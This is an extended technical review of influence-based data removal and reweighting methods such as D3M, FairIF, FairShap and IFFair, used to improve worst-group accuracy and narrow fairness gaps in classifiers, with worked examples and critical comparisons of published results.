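Park and colleagues tested the scores by training models on random halves of several datasets and comparing their outputs with the predicted ones. TRAK ranked the outputs about as well as the original datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Predicting the effect of D3M's removals is harder, because D3M removes a chosen set of images instead of a random half. Heo and colleagues found that adding up scores works worst for sets of similar examples, and the images D3M removes may well be similar.

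### An error in the printed formula

Jain and colleagues print the formula with 1 − p for the validation example as the last factor, whereas Park and colleagues use 1 − p for the training example.

The original is correct, which follows from the training loss. The loss on an example is −log p, which equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and its gradient is −(1 − p)∇f. The factor 1 − p is therefore computed from the training example and measures how strongly that example still changes the model during training. An image with p = 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, and one with p = 0.4 gets 0.6. In the version Jain and colleagues print, these two images would count equally if their gradients g were the same.

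An appendix to the paper's final version, *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, also has a stray minus sign in front of the formula. With that sign, D3M would delete the most helpful images. Worst-group accuracy rose in the experiments, so the code must have had the right sign. The other error is probably only in the text too.

### From scores to removals

Let τᵢ(G) be the average score of training image i over the validation images in group G, and let ℓ be the model's average loss on that group. The final score of image i is the weighted average of τᵢ(G) over all groups, with each group's weight proportional to e^(βℓ). Jain and colleagues set β to 1 and did not tune it.

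Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 1.2 and 0.2. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. A training image that has an effect of −0.4 on the first group and +0.6 on the second scores

0.73 × (−0.4) + 0.27 × 0.6 = −0.13,

so D3M removes it, although the plain average of its effects is +0.1. The decision depends on β:

| β | Weight of the worse group | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.10 | keep |
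| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 | borderline |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.13 | remove |
| very large | 1.00 | −0.40 | remove |

With more groups, the worst group gets a smaller share of the weight. If CelebA-Age had one group with a loss of 1.2 and three with a loss of 0.2, the worst group would get a weight of 0.48.

The image in this calculation is a trade-off example, and removing it should harm the second group more than it helps the first. D3M allows this because it uses only the weighted average. The weights also come from the original model, so they don't change if the removals make a different group the worst-served.

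The group scores are averages of margins, which is another reason they can differ from accuracy. Raising f from 5 to 6 on an image the model already gets right adds as much to the average as raising it from −0.5 to +0.5, which corrects a mistake.

A negative score does not prove that an image is bad. The TRAK scores from a single model, like influence scores, sum to zero at an exact minimum of the training loss, so some must be negative unless all are zero. On CelebA-Age, Jain and colleagues found that removing every image with a negative score took out slightly more images than was best.

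### Worst-group accuracy before and after

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four tasks: CelebA-Age, CelebA-Blond (the hair-colour task on CelebA), Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "not", which are more common in contradictions.

They compared D3M with several other methods:

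- GroupDRO is the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on CelebA, which trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group fares worst.
- Balancing makes the groups equally large, either by deleting examples from the larger ones or by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often.
- Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong.
- DFR keeps the features of an ordinary network and fits a new final layer on a balanced validation set.

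The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. Auto-D3M is a version of D3M that needs no group labels.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | none | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
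| D3M | validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balancing by deletion | training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balancing by resampling | training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M improved on ordinary training by 9 to 44 points and did about as well as methods that need group labels for every training example.

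Balancing CelebA-Age by deletion removes 30,000 of the 50,000 images, while D3M removed about 10,000 and got a better result. D3M also did better than removing the same number of images at random from the majority groups, which is good evidence that its scores identify the right individual images as well as the right group. Nahin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments did not include this kind of comparison.

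Dharmasiri and colleagues define the bias between a label and a feature as the feature's frequency within the class divided by its frequency overall. If half of the CelebA-Age images show old people, men make up 80% of the old people and 50% of everyone, so the bias between "old" and "male" is 1.6. Removing 10,000 images evenly from the two majority groups would lower it only to 1.5, while balancing the groups would lower it to 1. D3M's gain of 19 points therefore can't come from group sizes alone.

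However, balancing by *resampling* matched D3M's worst-group accuracy on CelebA-Age, 75.6%, without deleting 30,000 images. D3M's advantage over resampling is that it doesn't need group labels for the training set. Someone who already has those labels could resample instead and avoid training 100 extra models for the scores.

The results on Waterbirds depend on very few images. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of water birds on land, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Balancing the groups by deletion therefore leaves 224 images, yet it came within two points of D3M. The validation set has 133 images of water birds on land, which Jain and colleagues point out helps DFR because DFR trains directly on that set.

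### What happened to the other groups

Jain and colleagues write that D3M can preserve a model's overall accuracy, and Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, likewise reports that it maintains overall accuracy. For these four tasks, though, Jain and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the group accuracies, rather than overall accuracy. D3M raised balanced accuracy on every task.

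Balanced accuracy can rise even if only the worst group improves. Since the paper reports both balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy, we can work out how the other groups did. On CelebA-Age, the four group accuracies added up to 311.8 before the images were removed and 324.2 after. The group that started at 56.7% must have ended at 75.6% or more, because no group was below that. The other three groups therefore averaged 85.1% before and at most 82.9% after.

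| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Other groups' average, before | Other groups' average, after (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 75.5% | 83.7% | 82.8% |

(For MultiNLI, the paper's appendix gives D3M 75.5%, slightly less than the 76.0% in its main results.)

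So on three of the four tasks, D3M did not produce a Pareto improvement, because at least one other group lost accuracy. It may have produced one on Waterbirds, but the average does not rule out a loss in one group there too.

Overall accuracy on CelebA-Blond probably fell as well. Blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy, make up less than 1% of the images, so a gain of 44 points for them adds only about 0.4 points overall. If the other three groups each lost 3.4 points, overall accuracy would drop by about 3 points. Many people would accept that loss for a classifier that stops failing on blond men.

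D3M computes each image's effect on each group before combining these effects into one score, so the separate effects could be used to look for a better trade-off between groups. One could remove only the images that harm every group, or limit each group's predicted loss, as the linear programme in Pareto-LP-GA does. Jain and colleagues don't test either option.

### What the removed images have in common

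CelebA has annotations for many features besides age and gender, such as glasses and hair colour. Jain and colleagues used them to see which kinds of training image had the lowest scores. Images of young people with grey hair had low scores, as did images of old people with stubble or bushy eyebrows.

The paper reports that many of the images sampled from these categories had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair annotated as grey. The age classifier never sees the hair annotation, so that error can't explain why the image harmed old women or young men. A wrong age label could explain it, but the paper doesn't give the number of removed images that had one. The choice between deleting a mislabelled image and correcting it comes up again with other datasets.

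In another experiment, they deleted every training image in the five lowest-scoring categories:

- young people with grey hair
- young people with blond hair
- old people with stubble
- old people with bushy eyebrows
- old people with sideburns

Worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%, 12 points above ordinary training but 7 points below D3M. The categories are easier to understand than a list of 10,000 images, but they include many harmless images.

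Deleting whole categories can also introduce new errors. For example, a model trained without photographs of young people with grey hair may learn that grey hair always means old. The test defines its four groups only by age and gender, so this error would barely affect worst-group accuracy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also cautions against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, especially when the data are sensitive.

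### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Without any group labels, the problem has no general solution. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, the 50 it gets wrong could form a group, and its accuracy on that group would be zero. The same is true of every imperfect classifier, so a method can succeed only if something restricts which sets of images count as groups.

Auto-D3M assumes that the groups people care about are coherent, and that the model's predictions on them depend on different training images than its predictions on the rest of the class do. For each class, it takes every validation image's list of TRAK scores, one per training image, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which these lists vary most.

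Suppose four validation images of tench, a freshwater fish, depend on two training images, one of an angler holding a tench and one of a tench alone. Two of the validation images have scores of (4, 1) and the other two have (1, 3). The scores vary only along the direction (3, −2). The dot product of each image's scores with this direction is 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10 for the first two images and 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3 for the other two, so any cut-off between −3 and 10 separates them. Auto-D3M treats the images on each side of the cut-off as a group and runs D3M on the two groups.

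On CelebA-Age this did as well as D3M with real group labels, and on Waterbirds it recovered most of the gain. But the main direction of variation may be unrelated to the model's mistakes. For example, it could separate bright photographs from dark ones even if the model is equally accurate on both.

Some choices in these tests required human judgment. Jain and colleagues set the cut-off so that the group with lower accuracy contained 35% of the class's validation images, whatever its true size. For MultiNLI, they looked at several directions and picked the one that separated sentences with negation from those without, which requires knowing in advance that negation is the problem. Zewe notes that finding unknown groups takes some intuition about what to look for, and that the researchers hope to study this with human participants.

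### Tench with and without people

ImageNet is a more realistic test because it has no group labels. Jain and colleagues looked at seven of its 1,000 classes. For tench, the main direction separated photographs with people from those without, and for cauliflower it separated cooked from raw. These splits matched difficult subsets that earlier research had identified, which suggests that the splits are real but also that the test on these classes was not blind.

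They then compared Auto-D3M with ordinary D3M. For D3M, they sorted the validation images into two groups by hand, using a description such as "a person is present". The zero cut-off removed too many training images, so they chose the number to remove by searching on held-out data.

The table shows the results they give in full, for four of the classes. Overall ImageNet accuracy was 63.97% before any removals.

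| Class | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, D3M | Worst group, Auto-D3M | Overall, D3M | Overall, Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% | 63.71% | 63.87% |
| Tench | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 63.84% | 63.97% |
| Cauliflower | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 63.70% | 63.75% |
| Strawberry | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% | 63.88% | 63.79% |

Worst-group accuracy improved in every case. Auto-D3M nearly matched the hand-made groups for cauliflowers and strawberries, but it achieved little more than half of their gain for red wolves and about a fifth for tench.

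Jain and colleagues describe the effect on overall accuracy as insignificant, and the largest drop is only 0.27 points. But one class is a thousandth of ImageNet, so a small overall drop can outweigh a large gain in that class. If the overall figures come from the standard 50,000 test images, the model edited with D3M classified roughly 9 more of the 50 red wolf images correctly, but about 130 fewer images overall. The overall drop could be chance, since all eight comparisons use the same original model, which may have scored high by luck. Still, none of the eight edited models had higher overall accuracy than the original.

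### How little 25 test images can show

The accuracies for single ImageNet classes come from only 50 test images per class, which Jain and colleagues sorted into groups by hand. An even split would leave 25 per group. When a model's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50% on 25 images, that is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. With 10 images it would be 16 points, and getting it down to 5 points takes 100 images.

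Under an even split, D3M's gain for tench amounts to about two images, too few to rule out chance. The 30-point gain for red wolves is much harder to attribute to chance. Comparing two models on the same images somewhat reduces the error that comes from having few test images, because both models tend to fail on the hardest ones. Training more models does not reduce this error, because they are all tested on the same images.

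The lowest of several measured group accuracies is biased downward. If a model's true accuracy is 50% on each of two groups of 25 images, the lower of the two measured accuracies averages about 44%. Worst-group accuracy on small groups therefore tends to make a model's accuracy look more uneven across groups than it is.

The same problem affects the validation set, where small groups make both the losses and the scores noisy. The test results on Waterbirds are more reliable, because the smallest group has 642 test images. At 87.2% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points. D3M therefore clearly beat ordinary training, but the 1.8-point gap between D3M and DFR could be noise.

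### Newer methods and stronger baselines

Later evidence supports D3M's central idea, that a small share of the training data causes much of the harm, more strongly than it supports D3M's lead over other methods. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, also improve models by removing selected training examples. They found that even a few images can make a network rely on a spurious feature if the spurious feature is simple in those images and the real one is hard to learn.

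The comparison with GroupDRO looks weaker now. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) list published Waterbirds results of 91.4% for GroupDRO and 86.0% for Just Train Twice. Jain and colleagues measured 72.5% and 63.6% using ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Differences in network and training settings may account for much of the gap. Even ordinary training with equal weight for each class reached 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, as high as Auto-D3M in the 2024 paper. Comparing methods across papers is therefore not very informative unless the starting points match.

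Fazla and Hashemi's method keeps 10% of the training data and needs no group labels. It first trains a network with an emphasis on the easiest images, so that the network mostly learns the spurious feature. It then trains a second network to learn what the first did not. Images with a high loss in the first network are likely to be exceptions to the spurious pattern, so the method keeps these first. It chooses the rest from the other images, using their loss in the second network as a measure of how hard the real feature is to learn.

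The table compares this method with class-balanced training on all the data. The spurious feature is the background in three of the datasets and the colour of the digits in the fourth.

| Dataset | Worst group, all data | Worst group, selected 10% | Average, all data | Average, selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% | 91.8% |
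| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all four, while average accuracy rose on two and fell on two, probably partly because of the mix of groups in the test data. Suppose a model stops relying on a spurious correlation, and its accuracy falls from 98% to 93% on examples that fit the correlation and rises from 80% to 92% on those that break it. If 95% of the test examples fit the correlation, average accuracy falls from 97.1% to 93.0%. If only half do, it rises from 89.0% to 92.5%. The same change to the model can therefore lower or raise average accuracy, depending on whether the test data share the spurious correlation, though the majority groups lose 5 points in both cases.

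Choosing individual images did not always add much once the groups were known. A random 10% of Waterbirds, balanced across groups using group labels, reached 92.7% accuracy on the worst group, slightly above Fazla and Hashemi's method. On the coloured digits, their method did much better than the random balanced subset, with 83.4% against 71.7%. Their main comparisons don't include D3M.

Finding the minority examples now also takes much less computation. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) alters every training image in a fixed way and checks whether a fully trained model changes its prediction. The prediction rarely changes for images that fit the spurious pattern, because the model classifies them by a shared rule, but it changes far more often for images the model had to memorise. Rebalancing the data with the images found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds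 from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels. Auto-D3M raised it from 57.9% to 81.0%, but needed scores from 100 trained models, whereas Kumar's test needs two predictions per training image.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) introduces another method that needs no group labels for training. It did slightly better than GroupDRO on a skin-lesion image dataset, and on Waterbirds it matched or narrowly beat methods that use group labels for validation. It also shows how it divided the data, so users can check whether the groups it found matter.

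## Records about people: reweighting examples to narrow gaps between groups

D3M is meant to raise a model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. With records about people, such as census forms or loan applications, researchers often try to narrow the gap between two groups instead. For example, a model that uses census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year may miss a larger share of high earners among women than among men. Reweighting the training records should shrink that gap without lowering accuracy.

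### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

A disparity metric measures a model's performance for each group, or the gap between groups. Demographic parity requires a model to make positive predictions, such as "approve the loan", at the same rate in both groups. Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose true label is positive, such as applicants who would repay. Other metrics compare error rates, false positive rates or calibration (how well predicted probabilities match outcomes).

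Suppose a lender's model judges 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who would repay | 54 of 60 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 points |
| Approved, among those who would not | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 points |
| Approved, among all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 26 points |

The equal opportunity gap is 20 points, the demographic parity gap is 26 points, and the model predicts correctly for 170 of the 200 applicants, or 85%.

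The lender could close the first gap in two ways. It could approve eight more of the B applicants who would repay, which raises accuracy to 89% and is a Pareto improvement. Or it could reject 12 more of the A applicants who would repay, which lowers accuracy to 79% and helps nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second way "levelling down" and points out that the way to equalise a rate that loses the least accuracy often combines the two, so a smaller gap alone does not show that the disadvantaged group gained.

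When the positive label is more common in one group than another, even a perfect model would lose accuracy if it had to satisfy demographic parity. If the lender approved exactly those who would repay, the approval rates would be 60% and 40%. Making the rates equal would require at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200, so accuracy could not exceed 90%. In Adult, a dataset of 45,222 census records, 31.2% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn more than $50,000, so a perfect model's positive prediction rates would differ by 19.9 points. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested six types of classifier and found that reweighting for demographic parity reduced positive predictions in groups where the positive label was more common. The reduction was largest when such a group was also small.

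### Choosing the weights with a linear programme

Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, give each training record its own weight. They suspect that records with wrong labels cause much of the unfairness, and they want to reduce the weight of only those records.

The gap between two approval rates has no useful derivative, so a gap in loss replaces it for equal opportunity. Let f be the difference between the two groups' average losses on validation examples with a positive label. An influence function estimates how much removing training record i would change f (the score Fᵢ) and the total validation loss (the score Uᵢ). A positive score again means that keeping the record helps. Fᵢ is the difference between two entries of the record's influence vector, one for each group's positive examples.

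Let rᵢ be the share of record i's weight that the method takes away, from 0 (no change) to 1 (deletion). The linear programme is

minimise Σ rᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢFᵢ = −f, Σ rᵢUᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ 1.

The method looks for the smallest total reduction in the training examples' weights that cancels the measured gap between groups without raising the predicted validation loss. This preserves as much of the training data as possible.

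For example, suppose the average loss on applicants who would repay is 0.30 in group A and 0.50 in group B, so f is 0.20. The table shows the predicted effect of removing each of four training records.

| Record removed | Loss on A's repayers | Loss on B's repayers | Gap (F) | Loss on everyone (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
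| 4 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

Removing record 1 alone would close the gap, but it would raise the loss on everyone by 0.10. The best solution is to remove record 2 and halve the weight of record 1. The gap then changes by −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20, and the loss on everyone by −0.05 + 0.05 = 0. This reduces the total weight by 1.5 records.

The programme would close the gap by raising the loss on A's repayers from 0.30 to 0.425 and lowering the loss on B's repayers from 0.50 to 0.425. More than half of the narrowing therefore comes from worse predictions for A's repayers. The programme limits only the total loss, which would not rise, because better predictions for people who would *not* repay offset this harm.

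Removing records 2 and 3 instead would lower the loss on B's repayers by 0.05 and leave A's unchanged. That narrows the gap by only 0.05, the most possible with these four records without harming A's repayers. Li and Liu's programme could include a limit on harm to each group, as Pareto-LP-GA does for each class.

The method can give each record its own weight, but it mostly deletes records or leaves them unchanged, because linear programmes tend to produce weights at the ends of the allowed range. Here, at least one optimal solution gives fractional weights to no more than two records.

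### What "no utility cost" means

Li and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, some reduction in the training examples' weights narrows the gap without raising the validation loss. The main conditions are that the gap and the total loss do not depend on the model's parameters in the same way, and that the training gradients are varied enough to move the parameters in any direction.

The theorem covers only first-order effects, and it guarantees that the gap can narrow, but not that it can close. A first-order prediction can miss the entire increase in validation loss when the model is already near the minimum of that loss. Suppose a model has one parameter t, currently 0, its average validation loss is 0.40 + t²/2, and the gap between groups is 0.20 − t/2. Closing the gap requires t = 0.4. The loss curve is flat at t = 0, so the predicted increase is zero, but the loss actually rises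 from 0.40 to 0.48. The theorem excludes a model exactly at the minimum but not one very near it, where a well-trained model is likely to be.

The guarantee also concerns the loss, while users usually care about accuracy and approval rates. Li and Liu acknowledge this mismatch and the errors in influence-function estimates for large sets of records. To compensate, they add two settings to the programme and tune them on the validation set. One is the share of the measured gap to close, and the other is a required predicted improvement in utility, which serves as a safety margin. For logistic regression on Adult, the tuned settings were half of the gap in equal opportunity and a fifth of the largest predicted fall in validation loss.

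### Results on test data

Li and Liu tested the method on Adult and three other datasets: COMPAS (whether defendants reoffend), German Credit (whether borrowers are good risks) and Communities and Crime (whether a community has a low rate of violent crime). In most cases the gap on test data narrowed while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but in a few accuracy fell a little. Most of the methods they compared it with lost more accuracy.

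Other researchers who reran the method got less favourable results. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver used it with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Wang, Wu and He (2024), in *FairIF*, used logistic regression. The table shows accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points. For gradient boosting, the gap is between men and women.

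| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Adult | 80.3% | 78.7% | 45.1 | 15.9 |
| Gradient boosting | German Credit | 69.7% | 69.7% | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Gradient boosting | COMPAS | 66.6% | 66.3% | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| Logistic regression | Adult | 69.8% | 68.8% | 30.3 | 26.8 |
| Logistic regression | German Credit | 75.5% | 72.0% | 4.1 | 10.7 |
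| Logistic regression | COMPAS | 68.1% | 67.3% | 22.0 | 16.3 |

The gap narrowed in four of the six cases, and accuracy fell in all four. The large reduction in the gap on Adult came with a 1.6-point drop in accuracy. On German Credit, gradient boosting gave identical results before and after reweighting, which suggests that the method left the weights unchanged. Logistic regression did worse on both the gap and accuracy.

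Both reruns come from researchers promoting a rival method, who had less reason to tune this one carefully. Wang and colleagues' original model for Adult was also poor, since predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Li and Liu's test set for German Credit has 200 people, of whom about 140 are good risks. Even if these were split evenly between the two groups and the model recognised 80% of them, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) derives a limit on how far the demographic parity gap in a sample can differ from the gap in the population. The limit grows with 1/p₀ + 1/p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. This sum is 4 for equal groups and about 21 if one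 group makes up 5% of the population.

A method that adjusts a model until the gap disappears on one dataset may overfit to that dataset. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found this on COMPAS, where gaps were larger on test data than on training data, especially when training data were scarce. They penalised gaps during training instead of reweighting records, but weights fitted to a small validation set carry a similar risk. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) show in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that a dishonest model trainer can also distort influence scores.

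### FairIF and FairShap

FairIF, Wang and colleagues' method, can raise weights as well as lower them. It minimises the predicted gaps between groups in two rates, the share of positive examples the model classifies correctly and the share of negative examples it classifies correctly, and penalises large changes in weight. Wang and colleagues stress that FairIF needs group labels only in the validation set, which is useful when the law or privacy rules restrict collecting them. Li and Liu's formula also uses group labels only for validation records.

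In the logistic regression tests, FairIF lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the three datasets, less than Li and Liu's method did. It narrowed the equal-opportunity gap from 30.3 to 26.5 points on Adult, from 4.1 to 2.4 on German Credit and from 22.0 to 21.8 on COMPAS. On the CelebA photographs it narrowed the gap more, from 49.8 to 31.5 points, while accuracy stayed at 95.4%.

FairShap, proposed by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, uses Shapley values instead of influence functions. It estimates how much each training record contributes to the correct classification of each validation record, then averages these contributions within each group and label. The difference between the two groups' averages determines the record's weight. FairShap calculates the contributions for a simple classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training records, because a fast formula gives exact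 values for that classifier. Scoring the Adult dataset took about 13 seconds. The weights can be used to train any type of model.

With gradient boosting on Adult, FairShap reduced the equal-opportunity gap between men and women from 45.1 to 0.2 points, while accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.0%. But a much older method, which gives the same weight to everyone with the same group and label, got exactly the same results. It also beat Li and Liu's individual weights on both measures. So on this task, weighting records individually was no better than choosing the right weight for each combination of group and label.

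In another experiment, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver report results for each group separately. They trained a network on one collection of photographs to classify faces as male or female, and used a more balanced collection to compute the weights. FairShap raised accuracy on women from 63.5% to 78.2% and lowered it on men from 89.6% to 81.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.9%, and the gap between the groups narrowed. Someone who saw only these two improvements would not know that the model now misclassifies more men.

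### How IFFair chooses biased records

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up each training record's influence on all the training records in each group, which gives the record a score I₀ for the disadvantaged group and I₁ for the advantaged one. It then reduces the weight of "biased" records in one of two ways.

IFFair-Uniform counts a record as biased if it harms the disadvantaged group and helps the advantaged one, so I₀ is negative and I₁ is positive. It gives all biased records the same new weight, between 0 and 1. The method picks the weight that minimises the sum of several disparity metrics, each divided by its original value, without letting utility fall by more than a chosen percentage.

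IFFair-Diverse counts a record as biased if I₀ − I₁ is negative. This can include a record that helps both groups, such as one with I₀ = 1 and I₁ = 3. A linear programme much like Li and Liu's gives each biased record its own weight. It removes as little weight as possible while achieving chosen fractions of the largest predicted reduction in the gap and the largest predicted gain in utility.

Using training records instead of validation records weakens this design. At an exact minimum of an unregularised training loss, the gradients of the two groups cancel, so I₀ = −I₁ for every record. Every record with a nonzero score then looks like a trade-off example, and both versions select the same records. The predicted effect on the total loss, I₀ + I₁, is always zero, so the programme's utility constraint has no effect. Incomplete training or a penalty on large parameters prevents this exact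 cancellation, but the utility scores then reflect that incomplete training or penalty more than how the model will perform on new people.

### What IFFair achieved on seven datasets

Yang and colleagues tested IFFair with logistic regression and a two-layer neural network. For the network, they computed influence only in the last layer. Three of their four disparity metrics are the gaps between groups in positive predictions, false positive rates and error rates. The fourth, equalised odds, averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. They call the false positive gap "equality of opportunity", so their results under that name are not comparable with Li and Liu's, which concern true positives.

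They also measured utility by accuracy, F1-score and AUC. The F1-score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

With logistic regression, the gap did not widen in any of the 28 combinations of dataset and disparity metric. IFFair-Uniform cut the gap by more than half in 17 of them, and IFFair-Diverse did so in 19. With the network, IFFair-Diverse narrowed all 28 gaps but cut only 10 by more than half. The table shows some of the network's results before and after reweighting, with gaps in percentage points.

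| Dataset and groups | False positive gap | Error gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, age | 12.0 → 1.0 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 96.9% → 96.8% | 0.943 → 0.917 |
| German Credit, age | 16.7 → 2.3 | 13.6 → 4.1 | 76.0% → 79.0% | 0.800 → 0.771 |
| Law students, sex | 2.2 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 1.9 | 90.6% → 90.7% | 0.869 → 0.864 |
| Adult, sex | 11.3 → 6.7 | 11.5 → 11.3 | 84.2% → 84.1% | 0.896 → 0.893 |
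| COMPAS, race | 8.0 → 2.7 | 1.9 → 1.1 | 62.0% → 61.7% | 0.656 → 0.648 |
| Communities, race | 19.9 → 13.8 | 4.1 → 2.1 | 81.0% → 79.5% | 0.883 → 0.864 |
| Health care use, race | 15.3 → 4.6 | 7.5 → 7.1 | 85.2% → 85.2% | 0.834 → 0.816 |

The false positive gap shrank substantially on most datasets, but the error gap barely changed on Adult. Utility fell in 16 of 21 comparisons, with lower AUC on all seven datasets, a lower F1-score on five and lower accuracy on four. Yang and colleagues mention damage only in the two cases where IFFair scored lowest of all the methods they compared.

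With logistic regression, reweighting raised accuracy on the law students from 71.0% to 77.8% but lowered AUC from 0.866 to 0.825, so the model became worse at distinguishing students who would pass the bar exam from those who would not. Accuracy probably rose because reweighting shifted the model's predictions towards the more common label. The original model was also a weak starting point, since the network reached 90.6% accuracy without reweighting.

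Other methods sometimes offered a better trade-off than IFFair. On Adult with the network, Li and Liu's method, aimed at the false positive gap, narrowed that gap to 2.1 points with 84.0% accuracy, while IFFair left a gap of 6.7 points with 84.1% accuracy. Giving the same weight to everyone with the same group and label narrowed the gap to 0.4 points but lowered accuracy to 80.3%. On COMPAS, IFFair beat Li and Liu's method on both measures, with a gap of 2.7 points versus 4.4 and accuracy of 61.7% versus 61.2%.

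Yang and colleagues report gaps between groups rather than results for each group, but we can roughly estimate each group's error rate from the error gap and overall accuracy. In the Communities dataset, the groups are communities with larger and smaller shares of Black residents. If the two groups are equally large and the same one keeps the higher error rate, its error rate rose from 21.1% to 21.6%, and the other group's rose from 17.0% to 19.5%. Under these assumptions, the model became less accurate for both groups even though the error gap nearly halved.

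## Wrong labels: finding and correcting those that harm a group

Correcting a wrong label removes the error and keeps the record, while deleting or reweighting the record doesn't fix the label. Some of the CelebA images with the lowest D3M scores had labelling errors, and Li and Liu suspected that wrong labels cause much of the unfairness in models trained on records about people.

Correcting a wrong label can still help one class and harm another. Suppose the midpoint classifier's training point at 10 is labelled A instead of B. The class means are then 4 and 7 and the threshold is 5.5, so the classifier gets all four of class A's validation points right but only two of class B's four. Restoring the correct label moves the threshold back to 5, and the classifier then gets three of four right for each class. Class A loses one correct prediction, which it had only because of the wrong label.

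### Calibration within a group

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) studied how wrong labels affect several disparity metrics, mainly group calibration. A model is calibrated for a group if its confidence matches how often it is right about that group's members. For example, if it makes 100 predictions about them with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct.

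The expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy on a group. The group's predictions are sorted into ten ranges of confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each range, weighted by the number of predictions. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its predictions for 100 people and correct for 82 of them, and 60% confident for 300 others and correct for 174 (58%). The gaps are 8 and 2 points, so the calibration error is ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 2 = 3.5 points.

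A well-calibrated model does not always make useful predictions. If 30% of a group default on their loans and a model gives every member a 30% chance of default, the model is perfectly calibrated for that group, but its predictions do not separate those who will default from those who won't.

### Flipping labels at random

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on census records from California, customer records from a bank, and online comments. The models predicted, for example, whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a customer will default, or whether a comment is toxic. The researchers treated the existing labels as correct, flipped up to 30% of them at random, and compared the largest demographic group with the smallest.

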